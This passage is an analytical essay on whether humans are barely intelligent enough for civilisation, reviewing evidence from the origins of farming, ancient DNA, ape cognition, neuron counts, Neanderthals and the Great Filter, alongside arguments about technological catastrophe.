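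In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are doing more and more damage. He also warns against making policy for extreme and unlikely cases, since it is just as easy to imagine extreme cases that count against stronger government. His point about data is a fair objection to claims that the danger is already growing. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because a single discovery could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the years before it might look normal.

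In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing blindly from an urn. Inventors build on earlier inventions, so he thinks people could map which technologies lead to which, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. A good mechanic can similarly work out which of a car's thousands of parts has failed because he knows where to look. Ćirković accepts that nobody is close to having such a map, and it would also help anyone who wanted to make the dangerous inventions. Still, he identifies an assumption behind the argument that a cleverer species would simply draw faster, which is that the draws are blind. If people can learn which technologies are dangerous before inventing them, they need intelligence to do so.

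He adds that the number of would-be destroyers isn't fixed. He suspects that totalitarian rule creates many of them, in which case constant surveillance might add to the danger it was meant to prevent. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also rejects Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance, although its author conceded in the comments that Bostrom offers it as one consideration among others.

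If some discovery destroyed every civilisation, however intelligent, we should find no signs of others in space, and so far we have found none. But we would also find none if civilisations were very rare. Carl Sagan wrote in 1978 that despair about the survival of civilisations was "quite premature" (quoted in Nielsen, 2023).

### The ingenuity gap

The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon takes a position between the shortfall claim and the view that intelligence is beside the point. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), he argues that societies need a growing supply of ingenuity, meaning practical ideas for solving technical and social problems. More people, faster change and more complicated systems increase the demand for ingenuity, and a gap opens when demand grows faster than supply. The supply depends partly on intelligence, but also on schools, markets, research and politics.

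One of his examples is United Airlines Flight 232. In July 1989 the plane's tail engine broke up over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the crew lost normal control. With help from an instructor who happened to be on board, they learned to steer by varying the power of the two remaining engines. They crashed at Sioux City airport, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The crew's ingenuity saved these people, but the emergency required more of it than they had.

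A calculation with invented growth rates illustrates what extra intelligence might do. If supply and demand start out equal, and demand grows by 3 per cent a year while supply grows by 2 per cent, demand will exceed supply by 63 per cent after 50 years. A species intelligent enough to start with twice the supply would stay ahead for 71 years. If its intelligence also raised the growth of demand to 4 per cent a year, it would stay ahead for only 36 years. On this view, greater intelligence delays the shortfall, and whether the delay is long enough depends on the two growth rates. Nobody knows how to measure those rates, so it is hard to tell whether a real society has a gap or just a problem it has not solved yet.

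Homer-Dixon also thinks that social ingenuity, the ability to design good institutions, often limits the supply of technical ingenuity. Powerful groups can block reforms that would cost them money, even when there are many clever reformers. Agreeing on an institution can therefore run into the same problem as the race it is meant to stop, because every country may want a treaty but prefer that the others bear the burden. During the Cold War both sides knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and there were several near misses, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

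### Using intelligence to change the situation

A species can make its situation safer by changing the payoffs it faces, without anyone becoming kinder or more trusting. Bostrom describes how, in the early Cold War, American plans leaned towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. By the mid-1960s engineers and strategists had given both sides weapons that could survive an attack, above all missiles on submarines that the enemy couldn't find. Whoever struck first could then expect to be destroyed in return, so both sides had much less reason to try.

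Submarines discourage a first strike because they are hard to find, but the same inventiveness that produced them could also produce an easy way to track them, and striking first might become attractive again. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing down dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection comes first where possible. A more intelligent species might be better at telling dangerous inventions from protective ones, but it would also have less time between inventions.

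## How close to the threshold humans were when farming and industry began

The best evidence about the threshold claim is when people began to farm. People physically much like us lived by hunting and gathering for well over 100,000 years. Then, within a few thousand years of the end of the last glacial period 11,600 years ago, about ten separate populations started farming. If each began as soon as it was intelligent enough, they all reached that point at nearly the same time, although many had been out of contact for tens of thousands of years. It is more likely that the change in climate made farming practical for all of them.

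### Separate beginnings

In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001), Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger listed seven regions where people fairly certainly invented farming independently, and two more where the evidence was poor. Archaeologists have since confirmed that people in one of those two, highland New Guinea, were growing crops nearly 7,000 years ago. The table gives some of the paper's dates and includes places where farming arrived from elsewhere or not at all.

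| Region | First crops | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | Wheat and barley | Soon after 11,600 |
| Central Mexico | Squash, then maize | 10,000 (maize 6,200) |
| Northern China | Millet | At least 8,500 |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, marsh elder, squash | 6,000 |
| Japan | Rice from the mainland | 2,500 |
| California and Australia | None | Not before Europeans came |

Early farmers in each centre grew local plants and seem to have had no farming neighbours, so they probably didn't copy one another. Their starting dates span more than 5,000 years, which makes the coincidence in timing less striking than it sounds. But that span is still short compared with the time people had spent as foragers.

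The independent origins of farming also suggest when humans became intelligent enough to farm. The first farmers of West Africa and those of the Near East descended from populations that split at least 50,000 years ago. Either both populations evolved the necessary intelligence separately, or their common ancestors already had it. The second explanation is much simpler, and it means that people were intelligent enough to farm some 40,000 years before anyone did.

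This refutes the idea that people began to farm as soon as they could. It is weaker evidence against the threshold claim, because 50,000 years of evolution would add less than one unit to the margin in the earlier example.

### Why glacial climates kept people from farming

Richerson and colleagues think farming was impossible during the last glacial period. The air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 when the present warm period began, so plants grew less. Much of the world was also very dry. Worst of all, the climate kept changing. Sediments off Santa Barbara, California, show that the water temperature varied by about 8 °C during the glacial period, but by only about 2 °C since. Richerson and colleagues suggest that the kind of floods and droughts that farmers now face once a century might have come once a decade.

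Foragers can cope with an unstable climate by eating whatever is growing, but farmers have to commit to a few plants, and a plant that did well for one generation might fail throughout the next. Farming also takes time to develop, because people have to find crops that together make a balanced diet, learn to remove poisons, and reorganise their year and their division of labour. In the Near East, one of the fastest cases, it took about 4,000 years to get from light use of plants to settled farming villages. The glacial climate rarely stayed the same for that long.

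The history of the Natufians, who lived in the Levant, comes close to testing whether an unstable climate prevented farming. During a warm spell that began 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned about 12,900 years ago, they went back to a wandering life. Their successors domesticated the same plants once the climate had settled. Some archaeologists instead argue that hunger during the cold spell drove the Natufians to start planting. Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar swings earlier in the glacial period had not led to farming anywhere.

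People knew about edible seeds long before they began farming. At Ohalo II, a camp on the shore of the Sea of Galilee, people gathered wild cereals about 23,000 years ago. In 2015 Snir and colleagues reported that the camp also contained weeds that normally grow in tilled soil, and suggested that its inhabitants had tried growing crops on a small scale. If so, people had the idea of farming more than 11,000 years before it became established.

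### The previous warm period

In the 2025 discussion, one defender of the threshold claim agreed that the end of the glacial period triggered farming, but pointed out that glacial periods are short by the standards of human evolution. The last one lasted less than 2 per cent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. The warm period before it lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, and nobody farmed then. If people had been as intelligent then as they are now, they should have developed civilisation 100,000 years earlier.

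Richerson and colleagues partly agree. In 2001 they wrote that the people of that time were "very likely" neither cognitively nor culturally capable of developing agriculture, because they behaved in archaic ways. This is a large concession from the leading defenders of the climate explanation, but the evidence has changed since. In 2021 archaeologists reported shell beads more than 140,000 years old from a Moroccan cave. The beads don't show that their makers could farm, but they make it harder to call their makers' behaviour archaic.

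The climate may also have been less favourable than it sounds. Antarctic ice suggests that each of the four warm periods before the present one began with a short peak of warmth rather than a long plateau like that of the last 11,600 years. But other records suggest that the climate was stable for about 10,000 years, and carbon dioxide was plentiful, so the short peaks are not a full explanation.

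A better explanation for the absence of farming in the previous warm period is that few people were alive then. Suppose that about ten populations invented farming in the present warm period, that a twentieth as many people lived in the previous one, and that the number of inventions is proportional to the number of people. We should then expect an average of half an invention in a warm period of the same length, with about a 60 per cent chance of none. Nobody knows the true population, but on assumptions like these, the absence of farming is hardly surprising.

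It is natural to object that people had plenty of time to multiply. Population growth often follows the logistic equation, in which growth slows as numbers approach the maximum the land can feed. At a maximum growth rate *r*, the time needed to rise from a fraction *a* of that maximum to a fraction *b* is

(1/*r*) × ln[*b*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *b*))]

If *r* is 1 per cent a year, a population takes about 920 years to grow from 1 per cent of the maximum to 99 per cent. Numbers therefore stayed low because the land, as people then used it, could feed no more. Better techniques would have raised the limit, but Henrich's model implies that small populations are slow to improve their techniques. Populations could therefore have stayed small for a very long time even if people were no less intelligent than we are.

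They also lacked the small blades and grinding stones that early farmers depended on, which became common only after about 15,000 years ago. Foragers in Japan already lived in settled villages, made huge amounts of pottery and ate many plants 11,000 years ago, yet they domesticated nothing for another 8,000 years. Foragers in Australia and California never domesticated anything during the present warm period. This doesn't show that they were incapable of it, nor can we conclude that about people who foraged through the previous warm period.

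The reply from the previous warm period is therefore fairly weak. It shows that the climate was not the only obstacle, but not that the other obstacle was intelligence.

### Reay's case for climate and diet

In *How minimal is our intelligence?*, Reay offers a different explanation for why no civilisation arose 130,000 years ago. A city needs food that keeps through several bad years, which in practice means grain. The Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to Iraq, had an unusual variety of wild grains because it lies where three landmasses meet, and its long dry season suited them. But people also needed DHA, a fatty acid essential to the brain, which they originally got from fish in African lakes and rivers. Reay says a gene that appeared about 80,000 years ago let people make DHA from other foods, and only then could they move away from the lakes and rivers and reach the places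 where grain grew.

The part about grain is plausible and fits the climate explanation well. The part about DHA is implausible, at least as an explanation of why nobody reached the Fertile Crescent earlier, because archaeologists have found a *Homo sapiens* jaw in Israel that is about 180,000 years old.

Some of Reay's figures are wrong too. He puts the population density of foragers at one person per acre, or about 250 per square kilometre, whereas Richerson and colleagues call one per square kilometre very optimistic. His figure of 65,000 people living in Ur's 54 acres is equally doubtful, because it would make the city about ten times as crowded as Manhattan. Neither mistake affects his main point that the date of the first cities depended on much besides intelligence.

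### What skulls show

Chimpanzees have brains of about 400 cubic centimetres, and living humans average about 1,350. The human line gained most of this difference in the last two million years. In 2018 Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz found that *Homo sapiens* brains were already within the present size range 300,000 years ago. Brain shape kept changing and reached its present rounded form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

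The threshold argument depends on intelligence still rising when people began to farm. Intelligence may have levelled off long before then, if brain size is a good guide. If brain shape matters more, intelligence kept rising for much longer, but still seems to have stopped before farming began. Nobody knows how the change in shape affected people's thinking.

Human brains may have shrunk since farming began. DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 skulls and concluded that human brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. They suggested, partly by analogy with ants, that people needed smaller brains once they could rely on knowledge stored in the group. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last century and very few from around the supposed date of the change. They reanalysed the data and found no decline in the last 30,000 years. DeSilva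 and colleagues replied in 2023 that the shrinkage was real but its date was uncertain.

A modest change in average brain size would be weak evidence of a change in ability, because brain volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores among living people.

### What ancient DNA shows

Skeletons also contain DNA, and geneticists have begun to use it to look for changes in the brain that skulls can't show. In living people, they identify thousands of genetic variants that are slightly more common among those who do well on intelligence tests or stay longer at school. They then add up each person's variants, weighted by the strength of each association, to get a polygenic score. With enough ancient DNA, they can calculate the same score for people who died thousands of years ago.

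In the largest study of this kind, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the last 18,000 years. For each variant, they tested whether it became steadily more or less common beyond what migration and chance would explain. The genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Nearly all of the increase happened more than about 2,000 years ago. They found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume.

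These figures are smaller than the full standard deviation that a participant in the 2025 discussion quoted, and they shouldn't be converted directly into IQ points, because a standard deviation of the score corresponds to much less than a standard deviation of intelligence. The score in *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* explains about 5.2 per cent of the variation in intelligence, so its correlation with intelligence is the square root of that, about 0.23. One standard deviation of such a score therefore corresponds to 0.23 × 15, or about 3.4 IQ points. A rise of 0.74 would then correspond to about 2.5 points, rather than the 11 that a direct conversion would give. Variants missing from the score could add to this rise or cancel it.

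Even the estimate of 2.5 points may be too precise. The associations come from people who went to school and sat tests, and nobody did either for most of the period. A variant might keep a modern child studying for longer without having made a Bronze Age farmer any better at solving problems. Akbari and colleagues also found that the variants behind higher test scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. Evolution may have favoured them for their effects on the body, making the change in the score a by-product.

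Migration can also create false trends. Akbari and colleagues found an overwhelming trend in height, but it disappeared when they allowed for the way populations had mixed. The trend in schooling remained after the same correction. It also appeared when they used associations measured in East Asia, where the history of migration was different, and, much more weakly, when they used associations measured within families, which exclude most effects of upbringing. So the frequencies of genetic variants linked to schooling probably did change, but it is unclear how this affected anyone's ability.

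For similar reasons, nobody can use such scores to rank living populations. A variant in the score is often only a marker for a nearby variant that affects the trait, and the two may not occur together in other populations. How strongly a variant is associated with the trait also depends on schools, diet and wealth. Populations with equal ability could therefore have different average scores, and a real difference in ability might not show up in the scores. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people* warns that scores for much older humans such as Denisovans would probably be impossible to interpret, because their line separated from ours so long ago.

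The timing of the change matters more for the threshold claim than its size. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* reports that the genetic factors it links to cognition stagnated or decreased slightly between about 40,000 years ago and the arrival of farming. If this is right, they did not rise before farming, though they should have if rising intelligence had made farming possible. But few genomes from that period survive, and Europeans mostly got farming from the Near East, so their genes are poor evidence about why anyone invented it. Most such studies have this limitation, as Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) point out in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, which covers 7,244 people from five parts of the world.

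Abilities may also have changed at different rates. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports that, among 3,244 ancient people from western Eurasia, a score for general cognition rose over the last 18,000 years while a score related to language stayed the same. People may have had the language ability needed for civilisation long before the first civilisations began.

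### Whether evolution had reached a limit

As noted in the 2025 discussion, the date of the first farms is weak evidence of how far above the threshold humans were if the physical demands of a more intelligent brain had already stopped intelligence from rising. Those demands are high. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's resting energy, and 65 per cent in newborns. Larger brains also need longer connections, which take longer to carry signals unless they are also thicker. Doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent.

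Smaller nerve cells would save space, but they are less reliable. A nerve cell fires when tiny channels in its surface open, and heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. This hardly matters in a large fibre, but in one less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who worked on these calculations, expects improvements to the brain to bring diminishing returns rather than reach a fixed limit.

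The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig point to drawbacks unrelated to wiring. APS's *Is this as smart as we get?* reports their argument that any gain in intelligence would probably bring some other problem. For example, a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis would change how people walk. Hills and Hertwig also describe a Russian man with an extraordinary memory who had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every small change in them. Reay makes a similar argument from genetics. A variant that raised intelligence without drawbacks should have spread to everyone long ago, so the ones that only some people carry probably have drawbacks.

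That argument has a gap, since a variant may be rare only because it is new or its benefit is small. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg ask of any proposed improvement to human beings why evolution has not already made it, and they see three kinds of good answer. First, conditions may have changed, so that a drawback that once mattered no longer does. A brain that needed another 100 calories a day would have been dangerous in a famine, but today a slice of bread would supply them. Caesarean sections have likewise made large heads less dangerous. Second, evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and a trait people value, such as a talent for mathematics, may not do that. Third, evolution may have been unable to make the improvement, because it works slowly and can't pass through a worse design to reach a better one.

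These answers make it likely that intelligence could rise above the current human level, which matters for proposals such as embryo selection. They also show that intelligence could have stopped rising among foragers even though better brains were possible. If it did stop, the threshold claim loses its main support, though it could still be true.

### Why industry came so much later

Industry began some 11,000 years after farming. One might take this as a sign that humans were barely capable of industry, since a cleverer species would surely have needed less time. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a ball that spun when steam escaped from it, yet nobody had a useful steam engine until the 1700s.

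There are good explanations, unrelated to intelligence, for why Hero of Alexandria didn't build a practical steam engine. He lacked both the physics and the cheap coal that Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 depended on. Newcomen's engine used the weight of the atmosphere to push down a piston, and nobody knew that air has weight until the 1640s. It also burned so much coal that it was worth using only where coal was almost free, usually at a coal mine. The historian Robert Allen argued in 2009 that machines were profitable in eighteenth-century Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap, while elsewhere it made more sense to hire people.

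Institutions also take time to develop. In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd write that complex societies arose in two stages. Humans first evolved a capacity for cumulative culture, over several hundred thousand years, and large societies with complex institutions came much later. Richerson and colleagues note that social institutions usually change slowly because people enforce existing norms, even when different ones would serve them better. The number of people who could contribute also grew enormously, to about 750 million by 1760.

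Genetic change probably doesn't explain when industry began. The genetic trends that Akbari and colleagues found had almost stopped by about 2,000 years ago, long before the first steam engines. Japan, which began farming thousands of years after the Near East, built up modern industry within about 40 years of opening to foreign technology.

Industry began independently only once, so historians can't compare several beginnings as they can with farming. The argument from common ancestors still applies, though less strongly. People from every continent become engineers, including some whose recent ancestors were foragers, so the ability to learn engineering is probably at least 50,000 years old. Inventing engineering from nothing may take more ability than learning it, but inventors also learned most of what they knew from others.

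The long wait before industry began could mean that humans were only just intelligent enough to develop it, but it is equally consistent with humans being more capable and held back by small populations, little knowledge of physics and expensive fuel.

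## What other species show about intelligence and survival

Fossils and ancient DNA show how the human line changed, but they are little help in judging how much intelligence a civilisation takes. Living species help a little, because humans share many abilities with animals that have never built a civilisation. Other species also provide some evidence about whether intelligence protects a species or endangers it.

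### Apes and small children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young to have learned much from school or books. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or working out what they were trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses.

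| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. If so, much of the 100-unit gap between chimpanzees and humans in the earlier example comes from cumulative culture rather than inborn differences.

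They also considered another explanation, that humans may be unusually good at understanding causes they cannot see, including other people's intentions. The children did better on several physical tasks that involved a hidden cause, such as telling from a rattle which cup held the reward. This explanation would matter more for managing technology, where the cause of a harm is often hidden too.

The social result depends heavily on the copying task. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues later explained that children tend to follow the exact method they are shown, while apes often prefer to solve the problem their own way. So a chimpanzee with a low score may have learned something from the demonstration and ignored the rest.

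De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the apes were tested alone, without spoken instructions, by an experimenter of another species, while each child had a parent close by. They pointed out that chimpanzees copy other chimpanzees well enough to pass techniques from group to group. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences applied equally to the physical tasks, on which the chimpanzees did as well as the children. They argued that only the experimenter's species could explain why the apes did worse just on the social tasks, and that earlier research had found the experimenter's species made little difference. They added that the apes were bolder with strangers than the children were.

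Upbringing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap between apes and children. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) criticised nine comparisons of the two, including Herrmann's, because the apes and children differed in surroundings, past experience and how researchers had recruited them. A German toddler, unlike most captive apes, has spent two years among people who point at things. In one earlier experiment, the only two apes that had grown up in a human home or something like it used pointing about as well as the children did. Two apes are a very small sample, but the result suggests that evolution does not explain the whole gap. Tomasello and Call (2008) had defended such comparisons, arguing that there was no evidence that captivity makes apes less capable than wild ones.

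Perhaps the most serious problem is that the tasks may be too easy to reveal large differences. Many offered a choice of two or three cups, so an animal that guessed would be right half or a third of the time. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) tested three species of lemur, including the grey mouse lemur, whose brain is less than a two-hundredth the size of a chimpanzee's. The lemurs did worse than the apes and monkeys on the physical tasks, mainly at tracking hidden objects and using a stick, but matched them on the social ones.

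Equal scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that two species are equally intelligent. Herrmann's study is better evidence that humans differ from apes more in some abilities than in others, which weakens any argument that ranks both on a single scale. The study also compared apes aged 3 to 21 with toddlers, so it tested the abilities children have before most of their learning.

### Counting neurons

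Another way to compare species is to count the neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does much of the planning and reasoning. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's and has about three times as many neurons. But almost all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. These figures fit the idea that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have the most cortical neurons.

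Long-finned pilot whales may have more neurons in their cortex than humans do. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that they have about 37 billion by counting cells in thin slices of brain, a method that gives about 20 billion for humans. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped estimate the number of neurons in an elephant's brain by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei, expects whales to have far fewer than 37 billion, judging by their hoofed relatives. Until somebody uses both methods on the same whale brains, it is hard to know how whales compare with humans.

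Even an agreed neuron count would not establish how intelligent whales are, because neurons also differ in density, number of connections and signalling speed. Great intelligence would also not be enough for whales to start a technological civilisation, because they have no hands and cannot smelt metal under water. The threshold claim is therefore best read as applying only to species that live on land and already have a suitable body.

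### Neanderthals

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of living people, and they made glue from birch bark, used fire and hunted large animals. About 176,000 years ago, some of them broke off hundreds of stalagmites in Bruniquel Cave in France and arranged them in rings more than 300 metres from the entrance. They never farmed, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago.

The fact that Neanderthals never farmed doesn't show that they lacked the intelligence for civilisation, because no *Homo sapiens* had farmed by the time Neanderthals died out either. Both species lived mostly in glacial climates and in small groups. If all *Homo sapiens* had died out 40,000 years ago, a later archaeologist would have had just as much reason to call them incapable of civilisation.

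Neanderthals and modern humans may still have had inborn differences. Neanderthal brains were longer and less rounded than ours. In 2022 Pinson and colleagues reported that the usual modern form of the gene TKTL1 produces more neurons in developing brain tissue than the Neanderthal form does. Other researchers replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal form, so it is very unlikely to be what kept Neanderthals from farming.

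In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once, and that humans shut other species out of the niche by taking it over. Researchers still disagree about whether humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If humans did, they may look unique today partly because they removed their closest rivals. That fits Bostrom's point that humans fill the niche because they got there first, but it doesn't show how far their intelligence exceeded the minimum needed to fill it.

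### Farmers without foresight

Leafcutter ants have farmed for far longer than people. Workers cut pieces of leaf, carry them underground and chew them into a pulp, on which they grow the fungus that feeds the colony. They fertilize the fungus with their droppings, remove other moulds and carry bacteria that make antibiotics against a parasite that attacks it. A young queen takes a pellet of the fungus with her when she leaves to found a new nest. A large colony has several million workers, each with perhaps a few hundred thousand neurons.

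Ants started growing fungus about 66 million years ago, so farming alone doesn't require general intelligence. Human farming changes much faster. People domesticated hundreds of species within a few thousand years, while a leafcutter colony can't switch to another crop when its fungus fails. The intelligence that matters for a technological civilisation is whatever lets people keep inventing.

The ants also control pests and disease, a kind of management that no ant needs to understand. Colonies that did it badly died and others replaced them, which worked only because there were always many colonies.

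### Mayr's argument that intelligence is rarely useful

The biologist Ernst Mayr used the success of simpler animals to argue against searching for signals from other civilisations. In a 1995 debate with Carl Sagan, he estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth and that only one had the intelligence to found a civilisation. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, evolved perhaps 40 times, and Mills and colleagues report that Mayr therefore concluded that evolving them is "not at all improbable". He reasoned that if high intelligence were as useful as sight, it should also have evolved many times.

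Sagan answered that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid, and that the fossil record shows a general trend towards larger brains. He also thought that different evolutionary paths could lead to beings able to build a radio telescope.

Fifty billion species represent fewer than fifty billion separate chances for intelligence to evolve, because most have close relatives with nearly the same brain. Considerable intelligence has also evolved several times. The octopus uses tools and solves problems, though its last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm. But the final stretch, from clever animals to engineers, happened only once, and the first species to complete it may have kept others from doing so.

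Mayr's argument is strongest against the idea that evolution steadily favours intelligence. A large brain takes a lot of food and time to grow, and most animals do well without one. But a trait can be rare and still protect the species that has it, so the rarity of intelligence doesn't show that it is dangerous.

### Does intelligence shorten a species' life?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, compares *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years old, with horseshoe crabs, which have existed for over 450 million years, or 1,500 times as long. Cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, have existed for at least 2.7 billion years. Neither has anything like general intelligence, while humans have developed several ways to destroy themselves, nearly all in the last century. Klotz calls this the "existential risk paradox" and suggests that general intelligence may be the only survival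 strategy that threatens the species that uses it.

It is unfair to compare the age of our species with the age of a whole group of species, such as horseshoe crabs. Four species of horseshoe crab are alive today, and palaeontologists have described dozens of extinct ones. The group lasted because new species replaced those that died out. Humans also belong to long-lived groups, since primates have lasted more than 55 million years and mammals about 200 million. As a single species, *Homo erectus*, an earlier human with a brain well over half the size of ours, lasted nearly two million years.

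Klotz also picked groups that survived, as he admits. Many other simple creatures went extinct, including trilobites, which lived in the sea for about 270 million years.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, which is too short a time to show much about how long intelligent species last. If species last three million years on average and face a constant risk of extinction, about 90 per cent of them survive their first 300,000 years. If they last only one million years on average, about 74 per cent do. Surviving this long is almost equally likely in either case, so the youth of our species is not evidence against the survival value of intelligence.

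Studies of brain size and survival give mixed results. Klotz cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in the wild, but also that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. The mammal study supports his case less than it appears to, because mammals today are at risk mainly from people hunting them and taking their land. Slow breeding is dangerous for a species that competes for land with a more intelligent one, but humans also breed slowly, and their population has still reached eight billion.

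Klotz also examines mass extinctions, in which small bodies, a varied diet and the ability to burrow seem to have helped animals survive, while no study he cites found that intelligence did. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, mammals' brains grew larger only once the crisis was over. But no animal then could have seen an asteroid coming, and Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might deflect one, though he calls this speculative. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a small asteroid, Dimorphos, by crashing a spacecraft into it. Dimorphos is about 160 metres wide, while the object that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide and had roughly 250,000 times the volume. Klotz is therefore right that nobody has shown that people could deflect an asteroid that large.

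His most important argument, which doesn't depend on the horseshoe crabs, is that intelligence makes a species less safe if its technology adds more extinction risk than its intelligence removes. The natural risk of extinction is only about one in 30,000 per century, so even a small chance of self-destruction would outweigh the benefit of removing it entirely. However, this depends on how large the man-made risk is and whether it lasts, and comparisons with other animals can't show either.

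### Species that wreck their own surroundings

Klotz's claim that only intelligent species endanger themselves is doubtful. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for the men at a station there. The men soon left, and the island had no wolves. Thick mats of lichen, which reindeer eat in winter, covered much of it. The biologist David Klein counted the herd on several visits.

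| Year | Reindeer |
|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 |
| 1957 | 1,350 |
| 1963 | about 6,000 |
| 1966 | 42 |

The herd grew by about 32 per cent a year for 19 years. It lived on lichen that had built up over decades, and the reindeer ate it far faster than it grew back. Nearly all of them starved in the winter of 1963–64, one of the harshest on record in the area. Of the 42 that Klein found in 1966, only one was male, and he probably couldn't breed. The last reindeer on the island had died by the 1980s.

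The weather makes it harder to say how much of the crash was due to overgrazing, but a well-fed herd would probably have lost far fewer animals. The reindeer could not have predicted the crash, but Klein could see the damage to the lichen, and a manager could have prevented the crash by culling the herd to a set limit.

Cyanobacteria changed their surroundings on a much larger scale by giving off oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life that existed then. Oxygen may have started to build up in the air within about 100,000 years of the first photosynthesis that released it, or only hundreds of millions of years later, when production outpaced the gases that absorbed it. It had become a permanent part of the air by about 2.2 billion years ago. Some geologists think it set off a global ice age by destroying methane that had kept the planet warm. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe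 died out, because microbes left few fossils. The cyanobacteria survived, and so did microbes that live without oxygen, in mud and deep water.

So a species needs no intelligence to ruin its own food supply or alter the atmosphere. But the reindeer were confined to one island, so other herds were unaffected, and the cyanobacteria took a very long time to change the atmosphere. Humans live on every continent and can change it within a few generations. Intelligence greatly increases the speed and reach of the damage, but it also makes humans the only species able to notice what it is doing and stop.

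### The silence of the sky

Other planets could in principle provide the comparison that Earth can't. Mills and colleagues estimate that crossing the galaxy, even in slow ships, would take about 100 million years, a hundredth of the galaxy's age. Yet nobody has found signs of another civilisation. To explain this, Robin Hanson proposed in the 1990s that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy must be extremely unlikely. He called this the "Great Filter".

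The filter could be behind us or ahead. Suppose the galaxy has *N* suitable planets, a fraction *a* of them produce a civilisation like ours, and a fraction *b* of those civilisations go on to spread. The expected number that spread is

*N* × *a* × *b*

If *N* is ten billion and the result is less than one, *a* × *b* must be below one in ten billion. If civilisations like ours are rare enough to make *a* that small, *b* could be close to 1, and our prospects could be excellent. If one planet in a thousand produces such a civilisation, fewer than one civilisation in ten million ever spreads. Some people therefore think that finding ancient life on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. Klotz suggests that intelligence itself may be the filter.

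The silence is evidence only about the product, and human history doesn't help to separate the two parts. Anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where all the earlier steps succeeded, whether *a* is one in ten or one in ten billion. Ours is also the only civilisation anyone has observed, and it has neither spread nor destroyed itself.

Even a tiny *b* wouldn't show that civilisations destroy themselves. They might find that travel between stars takes too many resources, or not want to go. We might also have missed them. In 2018 Jason Wright and colleagues compared the search for radio signals so far to examining a hot tub's worth of water from the Earth's oceans.

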